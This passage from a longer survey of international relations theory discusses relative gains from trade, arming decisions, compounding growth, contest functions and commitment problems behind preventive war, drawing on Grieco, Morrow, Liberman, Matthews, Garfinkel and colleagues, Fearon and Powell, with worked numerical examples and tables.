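By this reasoning, an analyst who knew how much B would spend on arms could also calculate Grieco's k instead of guessing it. If A ends with 9 after matching B's arms spending, the deal is worth as much to A as it would be in Grieco's formula with k at 0.1. But the cost to A depends on B's whole gain, not just on the gap between their gains. If each side gained 10, there would be no gap, but A would still have to spend 1 on arms if B did.

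The figure of one half holds only if A can offset each unit of B's arms with one unit of its own. Where attack is easier than defense, or B makes weapons more cheaply, A needs more. If A has to spend three units for every unit B spends, B exhausts A's gain by putting just over a sixth of its own gain into arms. If defense is so easy that A needs only half a unit for each of B's, B can spend its whole gain on arms and A will still break even.

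### When rivals choose how much to arm

The calculation also takes B's arms spending as given. In *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade*, Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022) model two countries that each choose their own arms spending. The countries are at peace now but know the probability of a conflict later. Each divides its income between consumption, saving and arms. Savings provide resources for the future, and arms determine how the countries will divide those resources if a conflict comes.

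The larger country is a good target because it saves a larger share of its income than the smaller one. The smaller country has less to lose and more to win, so it spends a larger share of its income on arms. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist who studied conflict, had called a similar tendency the "paradox of power".

Trade raises both countries' current incomes, but the smaller one gains more relative to its size and puts a larger share of the increase into arms. As the difference in size grows, the larger country gains less from trade and faces a partner that spends more of its gain on weapons. Beyond some point, it does better without trade. Numerical examples suggest that the larger country is better off without trade over a wider range of sizes when conflict is more likely. If the countries are closer in size, trade remains best for both, despite the risk of conflict.

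This supports Morrow's conclusion for rivals of similar size and limits it for unequal ones. It also conflicts with Lieshout's expectation that states worry most about gaps when nearly equal in power. Near-equals have more reason to fear one another, but in this model they also divide the gains from trade more evenly, which leaves a smaller gap. However, Garfinkel and colleagues keep the probability of conflict fixed, whereas in Powell's model a state may attack because it has gained strength, which makes even a moderate gap between equals dangerous.

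Trade can also make both sides spend more on arms when neither gains more than the other. Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2011) added disputes over land, oil and water to a standard model of trade. They found that at some world prices, free trade increases the incentive to arm so much that the extra security costs exceed the gains from trade, leaving one or both rivals worse off. Suppose trade brings each side 5 but leads each to spend 6 more on arms. Both would then prefer no trade, although their gains are equal. This is consistent with Morrow's condition, since he claimed only that trade is worthwhile for a state that doesn't spend its whole gain on the military. But it shows that the military share may not be small when trade raises the value of what the rivals are fighting over.

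### Whether refusing makes a state safer

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, argued that security fears would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. He expected several great powers with shifting alliances, and thought unequal gains would be less dangerous in such a world. A state would be unlikely to make itself safer by cooperating less.

Suppose A refuses the deal, which would give A 10 and B 20, and B then gets 18 from another partner. The gap is now 18 instead of 10. Refusal narrows the gap only if B's next-best option is worth less than 10, so A has to be able to deprive B of more than half its gain. The United States and its allies had some chance of doing this to the Soviet Union because they controlled much of the advanced technology it wanted. Depriving B is much harder when several powers can supply the same goods and any of them may want better relations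 with B.

Shifting alliances also make it less clear whom A should try to hold back. If B could be A's ally against C in ten years, some of B's gain may eventually help protect A.

Liberman expected relative gains from trade to be small among the countries that threaten one another most. One possible reason is that the most threatening rivals are often similar in size, and in the later model by Garfinkel and colleagues, countries of similar size gain about equally. This claim about trade need not hold for an agreement that gives one side a technology the other already has.

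He also warned that economic conflict could make a potential threat worse. In the earlier illustration with a cost of war of 3, A gained 5 from the project if B stayed peaceful and lost 3 if B attacked. If A thinks the probability of an attack is 0.7, signing is worth 5 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −0.6, so A appears to do better by refusing. But suppose refusal might make B hostile enough to attack even at equal odds, in which case A would lose 3. If the chance of this is 20 percent, refusing is also worth −0.6, and if it is any higher, A should sign.

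It is harder to say how likely refusal is to provoke a war. Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, pointed out that trade makes both sides less willing to fight. A state thinking of starting a dispute is discouraged by having more to lose, but its target also has more to lose and may therefore make concessions, which makes starting a dispute more attractive. The net effect is indeterminate. Trade may still help in a crisis, because a state can show that it is serious by sacrificing trade instead of using force, and this makes a peaceful settlement more likely. These arguments mean that less trade need not lead to more disputes, though they don't cover the anger that an embargo might cause.

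Liberman criticized earlier studies for not separating policies meant to protect security from those meant to increase prosperity. A government that restricts imports from a rival may simply want to help its own producers. He based his argument that relative gains are unimportant on Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second.

### Two close rivals with fast growth

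All three arguments are weaker for two states that are well ahead of everyone else and regard each other as the main danger. The number of other states then does little to reassure A, because A gives nearly all the weight to B's gain. Refusal may also work better than Liberman expected. If nobody else can offer B what A offers, B's next-best option might be worth only 2. By refusing, A would reduce the gap from 10 to 2, but would give up its own gain of 10.

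Morrow's argument also holds only if A has time to notice B's buildup and respond before B can use its advantage. Suppose each side starts with 100 units of arms, and B adds 4 a year from what it gains by trade. A matches every addition two years late. After four years, B has 116 and A has 108, so B has just under 52 percent of the total. If B's additions double every year instead, to 4, 8, 16 and 32, it has 160 after four years while A has only 112, and B's share is almost 59 percent. Even if A's income also doubled every year, so that it could afford to match everything, it would be further behind than with steady additions, because B adds more during the two-year delay. If each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of arms and the stake is 100, B would attack whenever war cost it less than about 8.8, compared with 1.8 when additions are steady.

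A must also be able to turn its gains into an adequate defense. In the trade example, both sides gained income, and A could buy the same kinds of weapons as B. If the deal instead gave A cheaper food and B a new jet engine, A might have plenty of money and still be unable to buy or build an equally good engine before B put its own to use. Morrow's comparison of 10 with 20 would then be misleading.

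Provocation is still a danger between two close rivals, and perhaps a greater one, because a country that refuses to deal with its only serious rival risks making an enemy of the state that could harm it most.

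## Gains that build on earlier gains, 1996 to 2022

In Powell's 1991 model, two states collect the gains from a deal once, and then one of them may use its extra strength. John Matthews considered a series of deals in "Current Gains and Future Outcomes" (*International Security*, 1996). He argued that relative gains matter when they are cumulative, meaning that an advantage in one round improves a state's position in the next. If a partner's larger gain doesn't affect later rounds, a state has much less reason to refuse a profitable deal.

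Gains can add up over time without being cumulative in this sense. Suppose A starts with a capability of 100 and B with 110, and cooperation adds 30 to their combined capability in every round. The table shows their capabilities after ten rounds under four ways of dividing the 30. These numbers and the other growth figures below are illustrative and don't come from Matthews.

| Division of the 30 in each round | A after ten rounds | B after ten rounds | B's capability divided by A's |
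|---|---|---|---|
| 15 each | 250 | 260 | 1.04 |
| In proportion to capability | 243 | 267 | 1.10 |
| 10 to A, 20 to B | 200 | 310 | 1.55 |
| Everything to the stronger state | 100 | 410 | 4.10 |

B pulls well ahead when it gets 20 in each round, but its earlier gains don't increase its later ones. It would get 20 in the tenth round even if it had gained nothing in the first nine. When the stronger state takes all of each round's gain, the initial lead decides the outcome. If A had started with 111 instead of 100, A would have finished with 411 and B with 110.

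Proportional division is a difficult case for Matthews's argument. B gains more in each round because it is stronger, so its advantage helps it in the next round, yet the ratio stays at 1.10. The ratio rises only when B's share of the new gains is larger than its share of existing capability.

In some markets, gains build on earlier gains. A manufacturer with the largest output may have the lowest unit costs, which helps it win the next order and lower its costs again. Economists call this increasing returns. In farming and mining, by contrast, each expansion often brings in less than the last, because producers use the best land and the richest seams first. In war, holding territory can help a state win more of it. James Fearon modeled this in a 1996 draft, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, in which the land a state holds today affects its odds of winning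 a war in the next period.

Even where such feedback exists, an advantage compounds only if it lasts until the next round. If B consumes its extra 10, or if A can copy whatever made B more productive, the two may start the next round as equals.

### Level gains and growth gains

A deal can give a state a level gain, which raises its capability once without changing its growth rate, or a growth gain, which raises the growth rate. A shipment of machine tools is mostly a level gain. Teaching a country's engineers to design better machine tools may be a growth gain, if they then use each generation of tools to design a better one.

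Suppose A and B are equally strong and both grow by 5 percent a year. A deal that gives B a one-time increase of 10 percent raises the ratio of B's strength to A's to 1.10, where it stays if both keep growing at the same rate. A different deal raises B's growth rate to 5.5 percent. B is then only about 2 percent ahead after five years, but the ratio passes 1.10 after about 20 years and reaches 1.27 after 50. A's government should therefore worry more about the one-time gain if it expects its next crisis within five years, and more about the faster growth if it is planning decades ahead.

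Many apparent growth gains are level gains that arrive slowly. In Robert Solow's growth model, a country that starts saving more grows faster for a time, but each additional machine adds less to output than the one before, so growth eventually returns to its old rate. The country ends up richer by a fixed proportion than it would otherwise have been. A rival watching the first few years could easily mistake this for a permanent change in the growth rate.

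### When a lead widens by itself

Compounding is growth in which present capability helps produce further capability. Whether a lead widens in a compounding process depends on how strong this feedback is. Suppose a leader starts with a capability of 1.10 and a follower with 1, and the same rule determines how fast each one grows. X stands for a state's capability and dX/dt for the rate at which it grows.

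If dX/dt = X, growth is proportional to capability. A leader that is 10 percent larger than its rival also grows 10 percent faster in absolute terms, so the ratio between them never changes.

If a state's capability X grows according to dX/dt = √X, a state with 100 times the capability gains capability only 10 times as fast. Under this equation, √X rises by 1/2 in each unit of time. If the follower starts at 1 and the leader at 1.1, then at t = 18 the follower has (1 + 9)² = 100 and the leader has (1.049 + 9)², or about 101. The ratio of leader to follower has fallen from 1.1 to 1.01.

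If dX/dt = X², growth is more than proportional to capability, and X = X₀/(1 − X₀t), where X₀ is the starting value. If the follower starts at 1 and the leader at 1.1, then at t = 0.8 the follower has 1/0.2 = 5 and the leader has 1.1/0.12, or about 9.2. The ratio between them has risen from 1.1 to 1.83.

| Growth rule | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dX/dt = √X | 18 | 101 | 100 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.098 |
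| dX/dt = X | 4.6 | 110 | 100 | 1.10 | 10 | 0.095 |
| dX/dt = X² | 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.83 | 4.2 | 0.091 |

The lag, the time the follower takes to reach the leader's current capability, is nearly the same under all three rules. It also stays constant as the two states grow, because both follow the same rule and the follower reaches each level the same interval after the leader. Feedback changes how large a lead in capability that lag corresponds to. A lag of about a tenth of a unit of time corresponds to a lead of 1 percent at t = 18 under the square-root rule and 83 percent at t = 0.8 under the squared rule.

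So when both sides compound at equal rates, the ratio between them stays the same. For it to widen, one side needs a growth gain that the other doesn't get, or the feedback has to be more than proportional. The squared rule can only hold for a while, because under it the leader's capability would become infinite at t = 0.91. In any real case, something such as labor, energy or raw materials would run short before then, and the follower might begin to catch up while the leader was stuck.

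Morrow's argument that a state can match its rival's arms is weakest under the squared rule, because the gap grows quickly while the follower responds.

### What a lead is worth in a fight

The gap between leader and follower grows tenfold under the square-root rule, from 0.1 to about 1, while the ratio shrinks. Whether the follower is then safer depends on the contest function, the formula that links capabilities to chances of winning. Jack Hirshleifer compared two forms of this function in a 1989 article. In the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock had already used to study lobbying, A's chance of winning is A/(A + B). In the difference form, it depends on A − B, as in 1/(1 + exp(−0.1(A − B))).

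With capabilities of 11 and 10, both formulas give A a chance of about 0.52. Their results diverge when the two states grow at the same rate.

| Capabilities of A and B | A's chance, ratio form | A's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 10 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 110 and 100 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 1,100 and 1,000 | 0.52 | over 0.999 |

Combined with Powell's reasoning, this means that a deal can make war attractive even if it leaves the ratio unchanged. If the two states again split a stake of 100 equally in peace, then under the ratio form A would attack only if war cost it less than about 2.4, however large both states grew. Under the difference form, that threshold rises to about 23 after tenfold growth and almost 50 after hundredfold growth.

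A follower's position can improve under one form and worsen under the other. Under the square-root rule, the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.524 to 0.502 in the ratio form but rises from 0.502 to 0.524 in the difference form.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open, uniform ground, where both sides know what is happening and their forces don't tire. In such a battle, a side with no forces is certain to lose to one with any. He thought the difference form was better where there are refuges, where information is poor, or where a winning army becomes exhausted or distracted. A side with no forces then still has some chance of winning. Under the formula above, a state with no capability would still beat one with 11 about a quarter of the time.

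The result in the table's last row depends on keeping the coefficient at 0.1 while everything else grows a hundredfold, which assumes that one extra tank matters as much between two huge armies as between two small ones. If each army also has a hundred times as much ground to cover, a coefficient of 0.001 would be more sensible, and A's chance would go back to 0.52. The difference form is more worrying where a fixed margin is decisive, for example if a state needs a certain number of surviving missiles to deter an attack.

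Raising both capabilities to a power m before comparing them can also make the ratio form favor a small lead. With capabilities of 11 and 10, A has a 0.52 chance of winning when m = 1 and a 0.72 chance when m = 10. With m = 10, a 10 percent lead is valuable from the start, and it doesn't become more valuable when both sides grow at the same rate.

### Three rivals that traded

Governments have sometimes traded with a growing rival. Garfinkel and colleagues describe three cases in support of their model of trade and arming, but don't claim that the cases prove it.

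Trade between Britain and Germany nearly doubled between 1900 and the First World War. Imports from Britain's colonies supplied German industry, and banks in London helped finance the industrialization behind Germany's naval buildup. British shipyards used German sheet metal. Germany was growing faster and briefly caught up with Britain in total output in 1912 and 1913. Britain was preparing for a possible war by then, yet trade between the two countries grew by 10 percent from 1912 to 1913. Treasury officials thought that cutting off German trade during a war would damage Britain's own war effort.

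Matthews would probably expect Britain to object here, because Germany's growth was cumulative in the ordinary sense and was paying for warships. But Britain also gained a good deal from the trade, and it may have doubted that refusing to trade would slow Germany much. Britain's actions alone can't show which of these reasons mattered more.

Japan depended on the United States far more than the United States depended on Japan. Between 1937 and 1940 Japan imported 90 percent of the petroleum it used, and 66 percent of those imports came from the United States. The United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan in 1939. By 1941 it had doubled military spending, frozen Japanese assets and cut trade with Japan by more than half. Japan was already using oil to fight its war in Asia, so the United States had reason to stop selling it whether or not Japan's gains would have compounded. Japan's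 attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is consistent with Liberman's warning that economic conflict can make a threat worse.

American controls on exports to the Soviet bloc come closest to a policy against growth gains. By 1949 the United States had designed them to "prevent or delay further increase" in the bloc's war potential. Officials also thought the United States had traded with Japan for too long. America's allies began to drop their sanctions in 1954, once they no longer feared an imminent war. The United States still regarded trade with the Soviet Union mainly as a gift to it into the 1970s and 1980s. The United States and its allies differed in how much they expected to gain from the trade and how much danger they saw. Feedback in the Soviet economy can't explain why their policies diverged, because both were dealing with the same economy.

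### Saving, arming and trade in two periods

The model by Garfinkel and colleagues connects a rival's gain from trade to its later strength step by step. At the start, each country announces whether it wants to trade, and trade takes place only if both do. Each then divides its income Y between consumption C, saving Z and arms G. The second period is peaceful with probability 1 − q, and each country consumes what it saved. With probability q there is a conflict, and everything that both have saved goes into a common pool. A country's share of the pool, φ, follows the ratio form with an exponent m between 0 and 1. Each country maximizes

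U = ln C + w[q ln(φ(Z₁ + Z₂)) + (1 − q) ln Z]

where w is again the weight on the future, and Z without a number is the country's own saving. The logarithm means that an extra unit of consumption matters more to a country that has little. If q is 0, nobody arms.

A higher chance of conflict makes saving less attractive, because a country may have to share what it saves. It also makes the other country's savings worth fighting for, and the smaller country has more to win because the larger one holds most of the savings. The ratio form also helps the smaller country, since the first units of arms increase a country's share the most. Each country's arms raise the return on the other's, so a buildup by one encourages a buildup by the other.

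Trade enters the model by raising each country's income. Each country makes a different input, and final output is higher when producers can combine both. The larger country already has most of the combined resources, so its partner's exports add little to its output. The smaller country gets a much larger supply of something it lacks, and its own scarce product sells for a high price. This pattern appears in the paper's simple trade model, named after the economist Paul Armington, and in many more complicated ones.

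The numbers in this example follow from the model's equations but do not come from the paper. Suppose A starts with 100 and B with 10, conflict is certain (q = 1), and w and m are both 1. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with the other, is 5.

| | A without trade | A with trade | B without trade | B with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 103.7 | 10 | 16.4 |
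| Arms | 11.7 | 14.3 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Saving | 44.1 | 44.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Consumption now | 44.1 | 44.7 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| Share of the pool | 73% | 68% | 27% | 32% |
| Consumption later | 32.4 | 30.5 | 11.7 | 14.3 |

Trade raises A's income by almost 4 percent and B's by 64 percent. B saves nothing, with or without trade, and lives on its share of A's savings in the second period. With trade, A consumes 1.4 percent more in the first period and 6 percent less in the second, so it prefers not to trade.

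A puts about two-thirds of its gain from trade into arms, a larger share than B does, but only because B is arming. If B's arms had stayed at 4.2, A would have put about 7 percent of its gain into arms, whereas B would still have put about a third of its much larger gain into arms if A's had stayed at 11.7. Because of this difference, A worries about B's income.

A would accept trade on the same terms if the chance of conflict were one half, or if B were closer to it in size. The next table uses the same assumptions to show the size difference at which the larger country becomes indifferent.

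| Probability of conflict | The larger country refuses to trade when it is more than |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | about 47 times as large |
| 1/2 | about 19 times as large |
| 1 | about 6 times as large |

These figures fit the paper's finding on size and the probability of conflict. The exact thresholds depend on the assumptions, particularly about how different the two countries' products are. But a very large country refusing to trade with a very small one is far from the rivalries that realists usually have in mind. At a ratio of two to one, the larger country in this example accepts trade even when conflict is certain.

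In the paper's model, making the small country somewhat richer can also leave both countries better off, provided the two were initially fairly close in size. The small country arms more, but it also saves more, and its savings enlarge the pool. Expecting to trade again in the second period makes trade in the first more attractive, so the prospect of a long commercial relationship makes countries less likely to refuse trade.

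The choice of contest function also matters. In the example without trade, B's arms of 4.2 against A's 11.7 win it 27 percent of the pool, and would win the same share if both countries were ten times as large. Under the difference form with a coefficient of 0.1, the same arms would give B a 32 percent chance of winning, but at ten times the size its chance would be less than 0.1 percent. This isn't a full solution, because the countries would choose different amounts of arms under a different formula. Still, it suggests that a large country's fear of a small, heavily armed rival depends partly on an assumption about the contest function that is hard to check.

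Trade in this model brings only a level gain, a one-time increase in first-period income. Savings carry over one for one, and the model ends after the second period, so nothing can compound. If trade also raised B's growth rate, A might refuse to trade with a partner much closer to its own size, though the model can't show how close.

### Fighting to stop paying for arms

War can produce an advantage that builds on an earlier one. In the model just described, conflict occurs with a fixed probability, but in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025), the countries choose whether to fight. Two countries claim the same resource, arm, and then either fight over it or negotiate a division and trade. A settlement covers only the current period, so they may have to arm and bargain again in the next. A war destroys part of the resource and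 ends trade, but it gives the winner an advantage in later disputes and saves it the cost of future arms.

Suppose the resource yields 100 in each of two periods. In this much simpler version of the model, the future counts as much as the present and there is no trade. If the countries settle, each gets 50 and spends 10 on arms in each period, leaving each with 80 in total. If they fight in the first period, each has an even chance of winning everything, and the winner no longer needs arms in the second. Each can then expect 90, minus half of whatever the war destroys. War is better for both if it destroys less than 20 of the first period's 100. If arms cost only 2 per period, war is better only if it destroys less than 4.

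Each country would also be more willing to fight the more it cared about the future, because the winner collects its reward in the second period. If the second period counted half as much as the first, the threshold of 20 would fall to 10. Garfinkel and Syropoulos reach the same conclusion in their full model, where peace is more likely to last when countries discount the future heavily.

Gains from trade, by contrast, favor peace. If peaceful trade were worth 3 to each country in each period, the countries in the example would fight only if war destroyed less than 8. In the full model, large enough gains can keep the peace however the resource is distributed, and may even allow both countries to disarm if they are similar enough in size. When war is destructive enough, peace lasts even if the gains from trade are negligible.

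In the difficult cases between these, war does moderate damage and the two countries' products are too similar for trade to bring much. Armed peace then lasts only if the countries are sufficiently unequal. Equals gain the most from trade, but they also spend the most on arms, so each would save more by eliminating its rival. When the countries are unequal, the smaller one can't afford enough arms to make war promising, and the larger one doesn't need to spend as much to keep its share.

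This is almost the opposite of the 2022 result, in which inequality made trade unattractive. The two results are compatible because they concern different decisions. A much larger country may refuse to enrich a small rival that it expects to face in a conflict, while two near-equals may trade until one decides that a war now would cost less than decades of arming.

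## Why compensation can fail when power shifts, 1995 to 2018

Grieco proposed a side payment to correct an uneven deal, and by his formula B could always afford one. But if the deal also makes B stronger, the gap between the two states may reopen after A is paid. B could use its new strength to demand a larger share of whatever they divide next, so the payment would also have to cover A's later loss.

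Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that states generally have ways to compensate each other. They usually bargain over several issues at once, so they can trade a concession on one for a concession on another. But some compensation is due later, when the state that promised it may no longer need to provide it. A commitment problem exists when a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break its promise.

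### A promise that B would not keep

Fearon began by asking why rational states go to war when fighting is costly. Suppose two states claim a stake worth 100, each would win a war for it half the time, and fighting costs each of them 3. Each can then expect 47 from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 47. Because war is costly, such divisions exist under very broad conditions. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to identify what kept them from a division they both preferred, not just show that each expected to gain from fighting.

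Fearon found two convincing answers. States may hide how strong or determined they are to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. Or they may know everything about each other and still be unable to rely on each other's promises.

His model of preventive war is a case of unreliable promises. The stake now yields a benefit worth 1 in every period. B's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and will rise to p₂ in the next period, where it will stay. In each period B demands a share and A either accepts or fights, and the winner of a war keeps everything from then on. Once B is strong, it will demand the most that A would give up to avoid a war. A can foresee this. To keep A from attacking now, B can offer at most the whole of the current period's benefit, and A attacks anyway if

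w·p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − w)²

where w is the weight A puts on the next period and c is A's cost of war. Suppose w is 0.9, the two are equally strong today, and a war would cost A one full period's benefit. A attacks if B's chance is about to rise above 0.57. If war costs A ten periods' benefit, the figure is 0.67. When w is only 0.5, no rise is large enough, because A values the payment today too highly. As in Powell's 1991 model, patience makes the bargain harder to keep.

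A fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once B is stronger, even if B doesn't intend to attack anyone. Fearon illustrated this with the war over Kuwait in 1991. Even if Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great influence over the oil the United States relied on. He also cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If Taylor was right, fear of decline was common, though it doesn't follow that a reliable promise would have prevented those wars.

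Waltz had traced A's fear to uncertainty about what B will want. In Fearon's model, A knows what B will want, and B does not want war. B would like to commit now to making only moderate demands later, since that would spare it an attack while it is weak, but it cannot bind itself. A likewise cannot commit to fight later rather than give in to larger demands. If it could, B's bargaining position would not improve and A would have no reason to fight now.

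### How much B can pay

The same problem can stop a joint project without anyone going to war. In this illustration, which is not Fearon's, A and B will divide a stake of 100 after the project, and a war over it would reduce each side's payoff by 3. The project immediately gives A 5 and B 10, and it raises B's chance of winning a war from 0.50 to p. Without the project, each would get 50.

B will not accept less than it could expect from war, which is 100p − 3. If B takes exactly that, A gets the other 103 − 100p. Adding the 5 from the project, A has 108 − 100p. (When p is below 0.53, B's threat is too weak to move the division from 50 each.)

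| B's chance of winning (p) | B's share of the stake | A's total with no payment | A's total if B hands over its 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 52 | 53 | 63 | A accepts unaided |
| 0.58 | 55 | 50 | 60 | A is indifferent without a payment |
| 0.65 | 62 | 43 | 53 | A accepts if B pays at least 7 |
| 0.68 | 65 | 40 | 50 | B must pay the full 10 |
| 0.80 | 77 | 28 | 38 | A refuses |

In the earlier version without bargaining, B attacked at 0.55, so A refused the project. Here B asks for 52 instead of fighting, and A ends up 3 better off, so bargaining allows some projects that A would otherwise refuse. Above 0.58, A needs compensation, and above 0.68, even B's whole gain from the project is too small to provide it.

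At 0.80, A is still 12 short after receiving B's 10. B could promise to take 65 of the stake instead of 77. A would then have 50, and B would have 15 more than it gets without the project. B would make that promise sincerely. After the project, though, B can get 77 by threatening war, and A has nothing left to withhold. A expects this and refuses the project, so B forgoes the gain of 15.

In general, compensation can work as long as the rise in B's chance, multiplied by the stake, is no more than the project's total gains plus B's cost of war. Here that limit is 5 + 10 + 3 = 18. With a stake of 1,000, the same project would fail once p passed 0.518. The more the two states have at stake, the smaller the shift in strength that can make a project between them fail.

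The limit also depends on B having only its 10 to pay with. If B had savings of 12, it could pay A 22 in advance, and the project would go ahead even at 0.80. A rich state can therefore buy consent that a poor one can't, although either would gain from the deal.

B may also take more than its minimum. If B can make a final offer that A must accept or fight over, as in Fearon's model, B can claim 100p + 3. If A would still have had 50 without the project, the thresholds then fall to 0.52 and 0.62. If the two sides instead split evenly what they save by avoiding war, B gets 100p and the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.65, however costly war would be. This fits the Western export controls on the Soviet Union if the allies expected Soviet strength to count in bargaining even without a war.

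Suppose now that the project raises B's growth rate instead of raising its strength in one step. The two states start equal, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. Both would grow by 3 percent a year without the project, but B grows by 5 percent with it. B's chance then passes 0.58 after about 17 years and 0.68 after about 39. A can sign without asking for anything if they will divide the stake in ten years, but no payment out of the project's immediate gains is enough if they will divide it in fifty.

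Now suppose that A and B would each double their capability every five months without the project, and that the project shortens B's doubling time to four months but leaves A's unchanged. B passes the thresholds after about 9 and 22 months. By month 22, A is about 20 times as capable as it was at the start, and B about 43 times. If the project also shortened A's doubling time to four months, B's chance would stay at 0.50 and the problem would not arise. Fast growth makes compensation fail sooner only when the two rates differ.

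### How large a shift has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition under which such bargains break down. B is again the rising state. Let M be what a state can secure by fighting, counting all future periods, and let T be the present value of all the benefits to be divided.

In the current period B can offer A everything, which is worth 1. From the next period on, B will insist on at least its own war payoff, so A can count on no more than the rest. The best believable offer is therefore 1 + w[T − M_B(next)]. A fights if M_A(now) is larger. Since 1 + wT equals T, this becomes

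w·M_B(next) − M_B(now) > T − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)]

The left side measures how much B's war payoff grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two states save by not fighting. Bargaining breaks down when B's power grows by more than that surplus in a single period.

If war destroys a fraction d of the benefits and both states are very patient, the condition is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in B's chance of winning.

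| Share of the benefits that war destroys | War follows if B's chance rises by more than |
|---|---|
| 6 percent | 6.4 points |
| 10 percent | 11.1 points |
| 20 percent | 25 points |
| 30 percent | 42.9 points |

If war would destroy a third or more, no rise in B's chance of winning from even odds is large enough to cause war, since that chance can't exceed 1. On this account, two nuclear powers should rarely fight merely because one is gaining on the other.

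A shift in power is also less dangerous when A can veto it. If B were growing stronger without any project, A would have to choose between a war now, worth 47, and a peaceful share of 103 − 100p later. With no compensation available, A would attack once it expected p to exceed 0.56. In the project, A accepts at 0.56 and turns down a bad offer at 0.80 without going to war.

Powell showed that the same condition accounts for breakdowns in models of coups, long civil wars and politicians who shield a policy from their successors. In each, the side that is temporarily stronger uses its power because the weaker side can't promise restraint later. The mechanism is therefore more specific than a general appeal to anarchy, but agreement among models doesn't show how often real bargains fail for this reason.

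Powell emphasized shifts that are large and rapid. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, extended the analysis to shifts that unfold over any number of periods. He found that a slow but persistent shift can also cause war, sometimes after a delay.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how slow changes add up. Suppose the stake yields 100 a year, war would permanently destroy 6 percent of that, and w is 0.97. A's chance of winning falls by 3 points a year for ten years, from 0.50 to 0.20. The first year's drop is well short of what Powell's condition requires. But if A fights now, it can expect the equivalent of 47 a year forever. Even if B gave up the entire yield for all ten years, A would get only 24.8 a year afterwards, and the two periods together would be worth the equivalent of about 44.5 a year. So no peaceful arrangement is good enough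 for A, although no single year's change would have been a reason to fight.

If w is 0.95 instead, ten years of full payment followed by the smaller share is worth about 55 a year, and peace is possible again, because a less patient state gives more weight to the early payments. A may delay its attack when most of the shift is still some way off, since it can then collect concessions for several years and attack just before its position collapses.

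### Bargaining over the sources of strength

In these models, B grows stronger whatever A concedes. But when the states are dividing land, factories or technology, the concession itself may give B the strength to demand more. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon found that even then A does not have to refuse every concession, and the two do not have to fight immediately.

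In the model, one state proposes a division of territory in each period and the other accepts or fights. If the odds of winning a war change smoothly as land changes hands, the proposing state can always find a demand small enough that the other prefers to give in. War never occurs, and one state loses territory through a series of small concessions that Fearon, following Thomas Schelling, called "salami tactics".

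When each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, the proposing state can take a slice of the territory equal to c(1 − w)² in every period, where c is A's cost of war in units of what all the land yields in one period. With c at 1 and w at 0.9, each slice is 1 percent of the territory, so if A starts with half, it has no land left after 50 periods. If land had no effect on strength, the proposer could take 10 percent at once but nothing after that. Fear of later demands therefore makes A concede much less at a time, but A still loses all its land in the end. With w at 0.99, each slice is only 0.01 percent, and the process takes 5,000 periods.

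The long-run outcome depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning a war. If a state with somewhat less than half the land can still defend itself fairly well, the concessions lead toward a rough balance and then stop. If a small advantage in land gives a large advantage in war, the stronger state gradually eliminates the weaker one, or comes close to it, without fighting a battle.

War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in strength. Giving up a mountain pass or a river crossing may cause such a jump, and Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as an example of strategic territory. Suppose B would rather fight than keep its present share forever, and the least that would satisfy it includes such a pass. A would hand over the pass if B could promise to ask for nothing further. B can't, so a patient A fights. Indivisible stakes create the same danger, because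 even the smallest piece A can give up may shift too much power. Powell observed that in this model a jump of any size is enough to cause war if the states are patient. That seems too strong for the real world, where states have redrawn many borders along rivers and ridges without war.

The project at 0.80 resembles the mountain pass if A and B must carry it out all at once. If they can cut it into small pieces, A may be able to accept some of them.

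### When a broken agreement can be fatal

In the neoliberals' account, institutions and repeated interaction helped because a cheated state could respond in the next round. Fearon described two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit for tat can't prevent this, however long they expect to know each other, because the victim would be dead and unable to respond.

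Powell showed that patient states can't keep any agreement when striking first brings a large enough advantage. If the attacker's chance of winning is 0.5 + f and war destroys a share d of the benefits, agreements fail when 2f(1 − d) exceeds d. When war destroys 6 percent of the benefits, an advantage of just over 3 percentage points is enough. A state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, so negotiating shifts power toward the rival, much as power shifts from a declining state to a rising one.

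Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. The European governments of July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thought it more plausible that such advantages leave fewer acceptable settlements and so make other disputes harder to resolve.

His 2018 article, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, returned to how the threat of war limits cooperation. Arms reduction is a simple case, again with invented numbers. If A and B each have 100 weapons and B suddenly builds 5 more, its share rises to 51 percent. In the dispute over a stake of 100, with losses of 3 from fighting, B would expect 48 from attacking, against 50 from peace. If they have agreed to keep only 10 weapons each, the same 5 raise B's share to 60 percent and its expected result from attacking to 57. Both would save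 money by disarming further, but below a certain level each would fear that the other could build enough weapons to gain from attacking before its rival could respond.

### Making the promise unnecessary

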